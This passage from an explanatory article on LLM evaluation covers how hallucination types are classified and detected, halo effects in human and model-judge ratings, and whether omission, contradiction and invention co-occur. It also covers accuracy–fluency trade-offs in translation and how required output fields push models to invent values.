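The prompt can also permit invented content. If it asked for a plausible detail about the setting, D would be fine, and A would break the instruction by leaving such a detail out. Raters therefore need to see the whole prompt, including any developer instructions that the user never saw.

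### How well a detector separates the types

Xu and colleagues' results give some idea of whether a model can tell broken instructions from invented content. To build their test set, they had GPT-4o insert one error of a chosen type into each of many correct outputs. Two of the paper's authors checked whether each error matched its type, and the team edited or discarded those that didn't. The final set has 1,124 outputs with an error and 1,124 without.

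The paper's best model, HAD-14B, correctly judged whether an output contained a hallucination 89.10% of the time and chose the correct type, or "no hallucination", 83.05% of the time. The difference is about 136 outputs, or 12% of those with errors, in which the model noticed an error but gave it the wrong type. That share may be higher, because the paper's results for individual types imply an overall accuracy of about 76%, not 83%.

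The model was much better at some types than others. These are its F1 scores, out of 100, for the types closest to the restaurant example.

| Type | F1 |
|---|---|
| Baseless information | 85 |
| Contradiction with input content | 71 |
| Information omission | 71 |
| Task type inconsistency | 63 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | 47 |

HAD-14B identified only 44% of the broken requirements, and about half of the outputs it put in this category belonged elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained it on roughly 2,500 examples of broken requirements, compared with about 5,000 of baseless information. But it scored 90 on structural incoherence with similarly few examples, so a lack of training data probably isn't the whole explanation. Requirements are also more varied, since a sentence that is too long has little in common with one in the wrong tone.

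The model often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output. It also mixed up the two types of factual error, but more often missed factual errors altogether. Its scores were lowest on these, at 36 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors. Giving the model relevant passages from Wikipedia raised the score for inference errors to 52, which suggests that it often lacked the knowledge to spot them.

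The annotators agreed on 80.56% of the cases they checked, but they already knew which type of error GPT-4o was supposed to insert and only had to judge whether the result fitted. Choosing one of 11 types without that information would be harder, so the figure doesn't show that people can reliably tell the types apart.

Inserted errors may also be easier to classify than natural ones. Each faulty output in the test set has only one error, so none resembles F. HAD-14B beat GPT-4o on Xu and colleagues' own test set, where GPT-4o answered the yes/no question correctly only 63.1% of the time. But on a set of general responses that models had written themselves, GPT-4o was correct 81.3% of the time and HAD-14B 79.9%.

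### Choosing a definition

The broad definition suits someone who only needs to know whether an output is usable. A person who wanted a Spanish translation can't use a sentence about Paris, whatever the error is called. A single detector can flag both kinds of failure, and nobody has to decide how to label D when the prompt says "use only the record".

The narrow definition is more useful to someone trying to fix the model, because the two failures have different remedies. Bang and colleagues note that a model can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer when it is uncertain. Declining wouldn't help it stay within a word limit. Invented content is also harder for readers to spot than a sentence that is too long.

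Neither definition shows how much harm an error does. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a system that summarises a medical consultation. A summary that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but one that wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't affect the treatment.

Separate labels are better for most evaluations, because an evaluator can combine them later but can't recover them from a single hallucination rate. The benchmark FACTS Grounding, for instance, scores the two failures in separate steps. To get the broad rate, an evaluator would count the outputs that have at least one of the labels. D would then count once, even if the prompt said "use only the record" and the raters marked both an addition and a constraint violation.

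## Can raters keep the criteria apart?

Separate scores for grammar, omissions and additions are useful only if a low score on one doesn't lower the others. Output B has two grammatical errors, but it includes all three facts from the record and adds nothing. A rater who finds the sentence careless might still give it a low score for content. This is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text, or opinion of one aspect of it, affects their scores for other aspects. Psychologists described it in human ratings as early as 1920.

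A strong halo effect can lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. Someone who sees low scores for additions might spend weeks trying to stop a model from inventing facts when its only fault is bad grammar.

### Why scores on two criteria move together

If texts that score low for grammar also tend to score low for content, a halo effect is one of three possible explanations.

The definitions may overlap, in which case raters are right to count one fault under both criteria, as they can with "French" in output E. In output B, "price" for "priced" is a grammatical error that also makes the sentence less fluent.

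The texts may also really be good or bad in both grammar and content. If a weak model writes clumsy sentences and gets facts wrong, even perfect raters will give it low scores for both.

A correlation between the scores can't show which explanation is right. Leaving overlap aside, a simple model of halo is:

*score = actual quality on the criterion + overall impression + random error*

If the impression is unrelated to the actual quality and the errors are independent, then:

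*covariance of two scores = covariance of the actual qualities + variance of the impression*

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The evaluator observes only the left side of the equation, so the same value could come from the texts alone, the raters' impressions alone, or any mixture of the two.

Overlapping definitions can change results substantially even without a halo effect. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a model judge sorted the wrong answers of twelve models into failure categories. More than one category applied to 50.1% of the failures, but the method gave each failure a single label by running tests in a fixed order. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. The share of failures in the study's main category varied by 50 percentage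 points depending on the order.

In measurement theory, a measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't also pick up things it isn't supposed to measure. To test this, an evaluator needs to know something about the texts besides their scores, such as which are accurate but badly written.

### People and model judges on the same texts

In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) had people and model judges score the same texts on the same four criteria. The competing systems described sets of two to seven facts, and each set came in three versions. A factual input might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, a counterfactual one might give that year for Lady Gaga, and a fictional one might say that Wonyer Lator was born in 4397. A system that relied on what it had learned in training instead of the input would do badly on the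 altered versions.

Raters used a 7-point scale for each criterion. The table shows how well people agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | What the text should do | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No omissions | Include all the information in the input | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| No additions | Include only information from the input | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Grammaticality | Have no grammatical or spelling errors | 0.47 | 0.72 |
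| Fluency | Flow well and connect its parts naturally | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Raters agreed more on content than on form in both languages, perhaps because they could check content against a short list of facts. The raters were crowd workers who had passed a training task, and the organisers removed those who agreed too little with the others. Less carefully selected raters would probably agree less.

The evaluation covered 8,280 English texts and 3,240 Spanish ones, and at least two people rated each text. The four model judges were OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Their prompts contained the same information as the human raters' instructions.

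#### What the correlations show

In Spanish, people's scores for omissions and additions correlated at 0.89, and their scores for grammaticality and fluency correlated at 0.97. Content scores and form scores correlated at about 0.7.

The 0.97 is suspiciously high, because disagreement between raters limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. Each Spanish text had about two ratings per criterion. With agreement of 0.72, the reliability of an average of two ratings is roughly:

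*2 × 0.72 / (1 + 0.72) = 0.84*

If raters' errors on grammaticality were independent of their errors on fluency, the correlation couldn't be much above 0.84, even if the two qualities were perfectly correlated. This limit is rough because the agreement figures come from a subset of 72 texts, but the gap between it and the observed correlation is large. Raters probably carried the same errors from one question to the other. They may have treated the two questions as one, or some raters may have been harsher on everything.

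The same calculation doesn't show a halo between content and form, because the correlation of 0.7 is below the limit. Real differences between the systems could explain much of that correlation. Only three systems wrote Spanish texts, and one of them, DCU-NLG-Small, came last on all four criteria. People gave it 4.71 for omissions and 5.77 for grammaticality, compared with 6.07 and 6.61 for the leading system. Pooling one weak system with two strong ones produces a correlation even if raters judge each criterion separately.

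In English, people's content and form scores were again strongly correlated, while the model judges' scores were correlated more weakly and sometimes negatively. Sedoc and colleagues take this as a sign that writing quality affected people's content scores but not the judges'.

However, the judges very often gave the maximum score of 7. If nearly every text gets a 7 for grammaticality, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The weaker correlations could therefore partly reflect lenient scoring rather than a better ability to separate the criteria.

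#### An accurate system that wrote clumsily

One of the English systems, RDFpyrealb, provides a better test. It generates text from hand-written rules, so its output is fairly accurate but clumsy. DCU-NLG-Small also uses rules but then has a small language model rephrase the result, which improves the writing but makes it less accurate. SaarLST, which combines rules with a larger language model, did well on every criterion. These are their average scores across all the English data.

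| System | Scored by | No omissions | No additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | People | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 |
| SaarLST | Model judges | 6.85 | 6.80 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| RDFpyrealb | People | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| RDFpyrealb | Model judges | 6.78 | 6.73 | 5.88 | 5.85 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | People | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.09 | 5.07 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Model judges | 5.46 | 5.92 | 6.75 | 6.61 |

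Raters could judge content separately from form. They scored RDFpyrealb more than a point above DCU-NLG-Small for omissions but more than half a point below it for grammaticality. Raters who relied on a single overall impression would have preferred the same system on both criteria.

But people may have let the clumsy writing lower their content scores slightly. For omissions, people scored RDFpyrealb 0.32 points below SaarLST, while the model judges scored it only 0.07 below. The model judges' leniency doesn't explain the difference, because both groups put about 1.4 points between the best and worst of the six systems. The evidence is weaker for additions, where people and model judges both ranked RDFpyrealb fourth.

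The competition also included human-written descriptions from 2020. People and judges both ranked them second to last of eight for grammaticality. For omissions, the judges ranked them third and people sixth, which fits the same pattern. But for additions, the judges ranked them slightly lower than people did.

Nobody established how many facts each text left out, so the judges might have missed omissions that people noticed. Clumsy writing can also make a fact hard to find, and a low content score is reasonable when a sentence is too awkward to understand.

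#### Strange facts and grammar scores

Strange content could also lower scores for grammar, a halo effect in the other direction. People gave most systems lower grammaticality scores on counterfactual inputs than on factual ones. For OSU-CompLing, a small fine-tuned language model, people's average score fell from 5.54 to 4.97, while the model judges' average fell only from 6.79 to 6.66.

RDFpyrealb's results suggest that strange facts alone didn't lower the other systems' grammaticality scores. Its rules should produce much the same sentence whether the input is about Barack Obama or Lady Gaga, so if strange content made people rate grammaticality lower, its scores would have fallen too. But its average human score rose slightly, from 4.32 to 4.38. The other systems may have written worse sentences when the facts were unfamiliar, although it isn't clear why the judges' scores barely reflected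 this.

### Damaging one aspect of a text

Evaluators can't always be sure what is wrong with a text, so they can test raters by deliberately damaging a good one. If the damage affects only grammar, only the scores that cover grammar should fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this method to test an earlier generation of model judges in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*

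In the first test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated summaries that human experts had already scored for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. GPT-3.5's scores on the different criteria mostly correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' did. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for another criterion better than their scores for the same one. Its written explanations also brought in criteria other than the one it was rating.

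This is the opposite of the GEM result, in which people's content and form scores correlated more strongly than the judges' did. But the GEM raters were crowd workers, not experts, and the GEM judges were newer models. Both results are also raw correlations, so the damage test is more informative.

The researchers started with 1,000 good texts and had GPT-4 damage each in 18 ways. For example, they changed verb forms, swapped the order of sentences, deleted a sentence or added details that the source didn't support. The model then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria, one at a time. For each kind of damage and each criterion, they calculated:

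*average drop = average of (score for the original − score for the damaged text)*

The drop should be large for criteria that cover the damage and close to zero for the rest. Forty annotators judged a sample of the damaged texts to confirm which criteria should be affected. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

GPT-3.5's average drops for damage to grammar and content were as follows.

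| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Informativeness | No contradictions | No invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb forms | 2.97 | 2.43 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| An invented continuation | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Swapped people or things | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.77 | 2.91 | 2.64 |
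| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.41 |

The large drops in fluency in the first two rows are correct, because the definition of fluency includes grammar. But the scores for contradictions and invented content shouldn't have dropped too. Spelling mistakes lowered the contradiction score by 1.22, although a misspelled word doesn't contradict the source. A judge like GPT-3.5 could therefore mark B down for content even though its content is perfect.

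Invented details caused much less confusion. They lowered the score for invented content by 2.17 but the grammaticality score by only 0.41, so the judge could mostly mark a sentence like D as unsupported without marking down its grammar. An invented continuation had almost no effect on unrelated scores, but it lowered the relevant score by only 1.01.

The most serious confusion was that facts contradicting the source lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78, nearly as much as wrong verb forms did. A swapped fact such as "French" in E isn't a grammatical error, though it's debatable whether it also counts as invented. A low grammar score from GPT-3.5 could therefore mean either bad grammar or a wrong fact.

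GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained to act as a judge, did worst on both. All three models are old, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current judges. The method is still useful, because anyone can repeat it on a new model with their own texts and criteria.

#### Later tests

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to newer judges. A judge should change its verdict after a small edit that affects the quality it is supposed to measure, and keep it after an edit that doesn't. Agreement with human labels can't replace this test, because a judge could match many of them without assessing the intended quality. Simple classifiers given only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

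Another approach is to look for existing outputs on which the criteria conflict. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected separate human judgments for each criterion on responses to prompts with images. In some pairs, one response had better logic while the other had fewer hallucinations. A judge that applies its overall preference to both criteria will get at least one of them wrong.

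### Measuring halo in essay scores

Damaged texts are artificial, and ordinary texts don't come with a record of their true quality. One alternative is to estimate each text's overall quality from many raters' scores, subtract that estimate from each rater's scores, and check whether what remains is still correlated across criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this in an audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

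Twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, giving 0 to 200 points for each of five competencies.

#### Residual halo

Raw correlations between the five scores were high, ranging from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the judge. But a good writer tends to do well on several competencies, so much of that is real. To remove it, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model called a many-facet Rasch model. For two neighbouring score levels, it estimates:

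*log(probability of the higher level / probability of the lower level) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − level difficulty*

Severity is how harshly a judge tends to score. The repetition effect accounts for differences between the three rounds of scoring, and the level difficulty is how hard each score level is to reach.

The model predicts a score for each essay, judge and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, scaled so that residuals are comparable. A judge's residual halo is the correlation between the judge's residuals on two competencies, averaged over all ten pairs.

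Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for every competency, but the judge gives it 160 for all five. All the residuals are positive, which suggests that a good overall impression raised every score. If the judge instead gives it 160 for two competencies and 80 for another two, some residuals are positive and others are negative. High scores for an excellent essay don't add to the estimated halo effect if the model predicted them.

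Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges but varied widely, from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

The measure gives each essay a single overall quality, so a real pattern of strengths and weaknesses can be counted as a halo. A judge that correctly saw merit in an essay that the others underrated would also have positive residuals on every competency.

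#### The comparison with people

The Portuguese essays had no separate scores from identified human raters, so Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays on a different list of criteria. The pooled residual halo in the people's scores was 0.148. The judges' average was 0.116 higher, just above the margin of 0.10 set in advance, so the judges appeared to have a stronger halo than people.

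He then had eleven of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and the result reversed when he analysed all the scores together.

| Essays | Model judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays for judges, English for people | 0.264 on average (0.15–0.49) | 0.148 pooled (0.00–0.26) |
| English set 7 for both | 0.19 median (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
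| English set 8 for both | 0.37 median (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no model judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. But the human raters' halo figures rose when the model judges were added to the analysis, even though the humans' scores had not changed. The figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 with only the two humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 with the model judges included.

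This probably happened because the analysis estimates an essay's quality from all the scores it is given. With eleven judges and two people, the estimate depends mostly on the judges. If the people value something in an essay that the models overlook, they will score that essay higher than predicted on every criterion, which will look like a halo. The joint analysis may therefore be biased against people, just as the original comparison may have been biased against the judges.

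Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. He notes that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, in response to a reviewer's concern. Model judges do seem to have a measurable halo effect, but these data don't show whether it is stronger than in trained people.

### Judging one criterion at a time

A natural remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge has no access to its earlier scores. A judge that scores all five competencies in one reply has access to its earlier scores when it gives the next one.

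Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Separate requests roughly halved the median residual halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and was not part of the original plan.

Some halo effect remained because the judge still reads the whole essay each time, so bad grammar can affect a content score even when the judge isn't asked about grammar. In the damage test, GPT-3.5 judged one criterion at a time and still confused the criteria.

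#### The effect on accuracy

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. Three models judged each output one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric (the list of criteria) in a single request. They divided the benchmarks into nine sets, so the three models gave 27 comparisons of accuracy.

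In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. The whole rubric was more accurate in two of those four, and separate requests in the other two. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two differences remained significant. Both were gains for the whole rubric on essays by English learners, of 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

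Those averages hide differences between criteria. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy on the learner essays rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. An evaluator who cares mainly about one criterion should therefore compare the methods on that criterion.

The choice of method did affect individual verdicts. The researchers repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests to find out how many verdicts would change even with the same method.

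| Judge | Verdicts that differed between methods | Verdicts that changed when repeated | Cost of separate requests compared with the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 times |

On the repeated sample, the share of verdicts that changed was 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points higher when the method was changed than when the same question was asked again. Separate requests needed 4.9 times as many calls, but the cost rose much less because most of it came from the text the models generated rather than the prompts.

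These results don't contradict the essay audit, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy, not halo. Human labels can contain a halo too. In one of their benchmarks, the labels for correctness correlated at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. Correct answers do tend to be more helpful, but if human raters also let helpfulness influence their correctness scores, a judge that kept the two apart would look less accurate.

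Requesting a separate rating for each criterion makes sense if someone needs to know which aspect of a text is weak. If they need only a total score, a single request for all the criteria is cheaper and may work just as well.

### Sharper definitions

Better definitions should help most when raters confuse two criteria because nobody has explained the difference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely researchers sometimes treat definitions. Human raters for a popular set of summaries had received a short definition of fluency that covered grammar and good writing. Of three later papers that had models judge the same summaries, one used that definition, one used its own, and one gave none. Without a shared definition, comparing the models' scores with the human ones can't show whether the models and the people judged the same thing.

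In tests by Hu and colleagues, more detailed definitions made people more consistent and brought their judgments closer to what the researchers expected. GPT-3.5 gave very similar scores however detailed the definitions were, and seemed to rely mostly on the name of the criterion. Still, its scores on different criteria became even more alike when the definitions were vague. Detail helped more for criteria with unfamiliar names, such as "non-hallucination", than for those with common ones.

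The researchers also told the model to consider only the criterion in question, which brought small and unstable improvements. Having the model list the relevant errors before scoring, check its own evaluation or read the definitions of the other criteria didn't reliably solve the problem either. Chehbouni and colleagues report that Feuer and colleagues confirmed the confusion between criteria in 2025 and also found that judges implicitly gave some criteria more weight than others.

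Recent results suggest that detailed instructions still have limited effects. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models. When the models judged whether answers were correct, detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores more stable when the wording of the prompt changed. Neither study measured halo directly, and a judge can give stable scores while still mixing up the criteria, so these results don't show that detailed instructions reduce halo.

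Some criteria may be too vague for any definition to fix. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed much less on some safety criteria than on others. The paper suggests that they are better suited to detecting clear, surface-level signs than to judging behavior that depends on context.

### Separate raters and the order of questions

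Evaluators can also assign each criterion to a different rater. A rater who scores only additions can't adjust that score to match a grammar score, and a harsh rater can affect only one of the scores. But the content raters still see B's grammatical errors and may think less of its content because of them. An editor could correct the grammar before they see the text, provided the corrections don't change what it says.

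Using a different model for each criterion is riskier because models differ in severity. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. If a harsh model scored grammar and a lenient one scored additions, a text could appear to have bad grammar only because of which model scored it. Separate requests to the same model avoid this. Trained people are less of a concern, since the two human raters of each set of English essays differed in severity by no more than 1% of the scale.

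If one person has to score everything, the order of the questions can help keep the criteria apart. Having raters judge fluency before they see the intended meaning, as in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, keeps errors in meaning from influencing their fluency scores, but it can't stop clumsy writing from influencing their later adequacy scores. Asking half of the raters about content first would show whether the order matters, although those raters would then know about errors in meaning when they judged fluency.

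The damage test also works on human raters. An evaluator could give output A to some raters and output B to others, without telling them that the two differ only in grammar. If B gets lower scores for additions, grammar is affecting the raters' judgment of content, and the size of the drop measures how much.

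## Do the failures themselves go together?

Even if raters never confused one criterion with another, the failures might occur in the same outputs. Suppose a model omits something from 10% of its restaurant descriptions and invents something in 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 81% of the descriptions will have neither. If they always occur together, 90% will have neither, and if they never do, 80% will.

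Two failures go together if:

*share of outputs with both > share with one × share with the other*

If the left side is smaller, each failure makes the other less likely.

### Why failures cluster or trade off

A hard input can cause several failures at once. If the record for The Mill were in a language the model barely knew, the model might miss the price, guess the cuisine and write a clumsy sentence. A weak system makes several failures more likely on every input, so a better system can reduce them together. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a system of cooperating models recommended stroke treatments with an average hallucination rate of 20.6%, against 33.6% for a single model. The omission rate also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%.

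An input that makes one kind of failure more likely may make another less likely. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations. DeepSeek-R1's summaries of meetings included only 53.9% of the key facts, but the meetings supported 97.0% of the summaries' claims. For everyday chats, the figures were 86.4% and 93.8%. Omissions were more likely in summaries of long meetings, and unsupported claims in summaries of short, informal chats.

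One mistake can also break two rules. The invented details in output F put it over the word limit, so a model that writes many sentences like F will have high rates of both invented content and broken word limits. Some scoring rules also count one mistake twice. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well systems copy information from documents into forms, a made-up value in a field that should be blank lowers both precision and recall.

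Fixing one failure can cause another. A developer who sees F might tell the model to write less, and the model might respond with C, which invents nothing but omits the price. Training can have similar side effects. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dancing in Chains* that training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions made it less faithful to supplied text, while training Vicuna-7B to rely on supplied text made it worse at following instructions. A smaller, higher-quality training set gave better results than mixing the two kinds of data, so the trade-off was at least partly avoidable.

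### Two verdicts on the same answer

The FACTS Multimodal benchmark can be used to check whether two failures, omission and contradiction, go together. The benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A model judge then gives each answer two yes/no verdicts. The answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on no-contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image.

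Multiplying a model's two pass rates gives the share of answers that would pass both checks if the verdicts were unrelated. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share is 0.677 × 0.588, or 39.8%.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed coverage | 67.7% | 59.9% |
| Passed no-contradiction | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| Expected to pass both if unrelated | 39.8% | 38.8% |
| Passed both | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| Expected to fail both if unrelated | 13.3% | 14.2% |
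| Failed both | 20.4% | 19.5% |

For both models, answers that missed essential facts were also more likely to contain contradictions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts, 69% of its answers were free of contradictions, compared with 37% when it didn't. The same pattern holds for all 15 models on the leaderboard, where the share of answers passing both verdicts is 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher than it would be if the verdicts were independent.

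Some questions are harder than others, which would produce this pattern, but part of it comes from single mistakes that fail both verdicts. One question asks for the genus of a butterfly, which is *Racta*. The model answered *Thymelicus*, so it missed the only essential fact and also contradicted it. This is the same kind of error as "French" in output E. The pass rates can't show how much of the pattern comes from each cause.

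Another example shows that adding detail can introduce errors. A model asked for an elaborate description of a mural covered all four essential facts, but it also said that the artist's signature was in white text on the mural. The name is actually in black text below the mural. A shorter description could have passed both verdicts.

The judge's mistakes also affect the figures. For each verdict, human annotators disagreed with more than a third of the failures the judge reported. Random mistakes would make the verdicts look less related than they are, but a tendency to judge the same answers too harshly on both verdicts would make them look more related.

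#### Contradiction is not invention

The no-contradiction verdict doesn't measure how much a model invents. "French" in output E would fail, but "by the river" in D would pass, so a model could add many unsupported details and still score well.

How much this matters depends on the task. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 hallucinated statements from summaries and found that most misrepresented the source, while only 17 added outside facts. Of those 17, 11 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. A check for contradictions would therefore catch most hallucinations in summaries like these.

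### Comparing models gives a different answer

Within each model, responses with better coverage also tend to be free of contradictions. But the Gemini models had a higher average pass rate than OpenAI's models for coverage and a lower one for not contradicting the facts.

| Family | Models | Coverage | No-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 67% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 59% | 60% |
| Claude | 4 | 56% | 47% |
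| Grok | 2 | 54% | 27% |

Both patterns can hold because one compares a single model's answers to questions of varying difficulty, while the other compares different models' answers to the same questions. The models may differ in how much they include in their answers.

Suppose two models, one cautious and one talkative, answer equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Within each group of questions, the two verdicts are unrelated.

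| | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: coverage, no-contradiction | 80%, 90% | 90%, 80% |
| Hard questions: coverage, no-contradiction | 40%, 40% | 50%, 30% |
| All questions: coverage, no-contradiction | 60%, 65% | 70%, 55% |
| Expected to pass both if unrelated | 39% | 38.5% |
| Pass both | 44% | 43.5% |

The talkative model covers more and contradicts more on every kind of question. But each model does better on both verdicts when the question is easy, so each passes both more often than it would if the two verdicts were independent. The cautious model's totals are almost the same as GPT-5's.

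This trade-off doesn't hold for every model family. The Claude and Grok models had lower average scores than Gemini on both verdicts. Across all 15 models, the two pass rates have a correlation of about 0.5, because some models were worse at both. Among the eight models with the most answers that passed both verdicts, all from Google or OpenAI, the correlation is about −0.7.

That negative figure is weak evidence of a trade-off. A model with low coverage can only reach the top eight if it has few contradictions, so choosing the top eight tends to create a negative correlation even if there is none across all models. Eight models from two companies are also a very small sample.

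### Accuracy and fluency in translation

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in translation. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, they converted error marks from several translation competitions into separate accuracy and fluency scores, each out of 25. Across all the translations, the scores had a positive correlation of 0.39, but among different translations of the same sentence, the correlation was usually negative. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a relationship in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

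For example, these are the scores for three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book."

| German verb | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *habe ausgestellt* ("have issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *stellte aus* ("issued", in a tense mostly used in formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

Choosing a verb means trading naturalness against precision, since the best verb on either measure is the worst on the other. Across a whole collection, differences in sentence difficulty hide this trade-off, because both scores tend to be lower for hard sentences and higher for easy ones.

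Lim and colleagues explain the trade-off with probabilities. For any one source sentence:

*log P(translation given source) = log P(source given translation) + log P(translation) + a constant*

On the right side, the first term measures accuracy, because a translation that preserves the meaning makes it easy to recover the source. The second measures fluency, because natural sentences are more probable. If a translator considers only good translations, the left side is about the same for all of them, so a translation with higher accuracy must have lower fluency.

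This explanation fits a translation model's probabilities better than it fits human judgments. Sentences with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities weren't the ones with a strong trade-off in the human scores. The scoring method, MQM, may also have contributed to the trade-off in the human scores, because it undercounts fluency errors that coincide with accuracy errors. It affects the positive correlation too, because it gives a translation too garbled to analyse zero for both accuracy and fluency.

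#### A limit on the best systems

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, proved that a similar trade-off applies to whole translation systems. They define accuracy as closeness in meaning to the source or a reference translation. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could distinguish its translations, taken together, from text originally written in the target language. They then define:

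*A(N) = the highest accuracy possible for a system with naturalness of at least N*

A(N) cannot rise as N rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. The more important argument is that the most accurate system almost never produces text that matches the target language perfectly, so at some point making the text more natural must reduce its accuracy.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

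The limit matters only for systems close to it. A poor system can improve in both accuracy and fluency. In a 2024 translation competition, the two rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, higher accuracy tended to come with lower fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

The trade-off also concerns naturalness, not grammar. "My female teacher is nice" is grammatical, and anyone can correct the grammar of output B without losing a fact. The proof therefore doesn't imply that a model can't produce text that is both valid and accurate.

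### Required fields and invented values

Output formats can cause invention directly, as when the guidebook's schema required an area that The Mill's record didn't give. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this on 13 models. The models read social media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text. They had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was invented.

The models answered in prose, in a JSON form that let them mark any field "insufficient evidence" or leave it empty, or in a form that required a value. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

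| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

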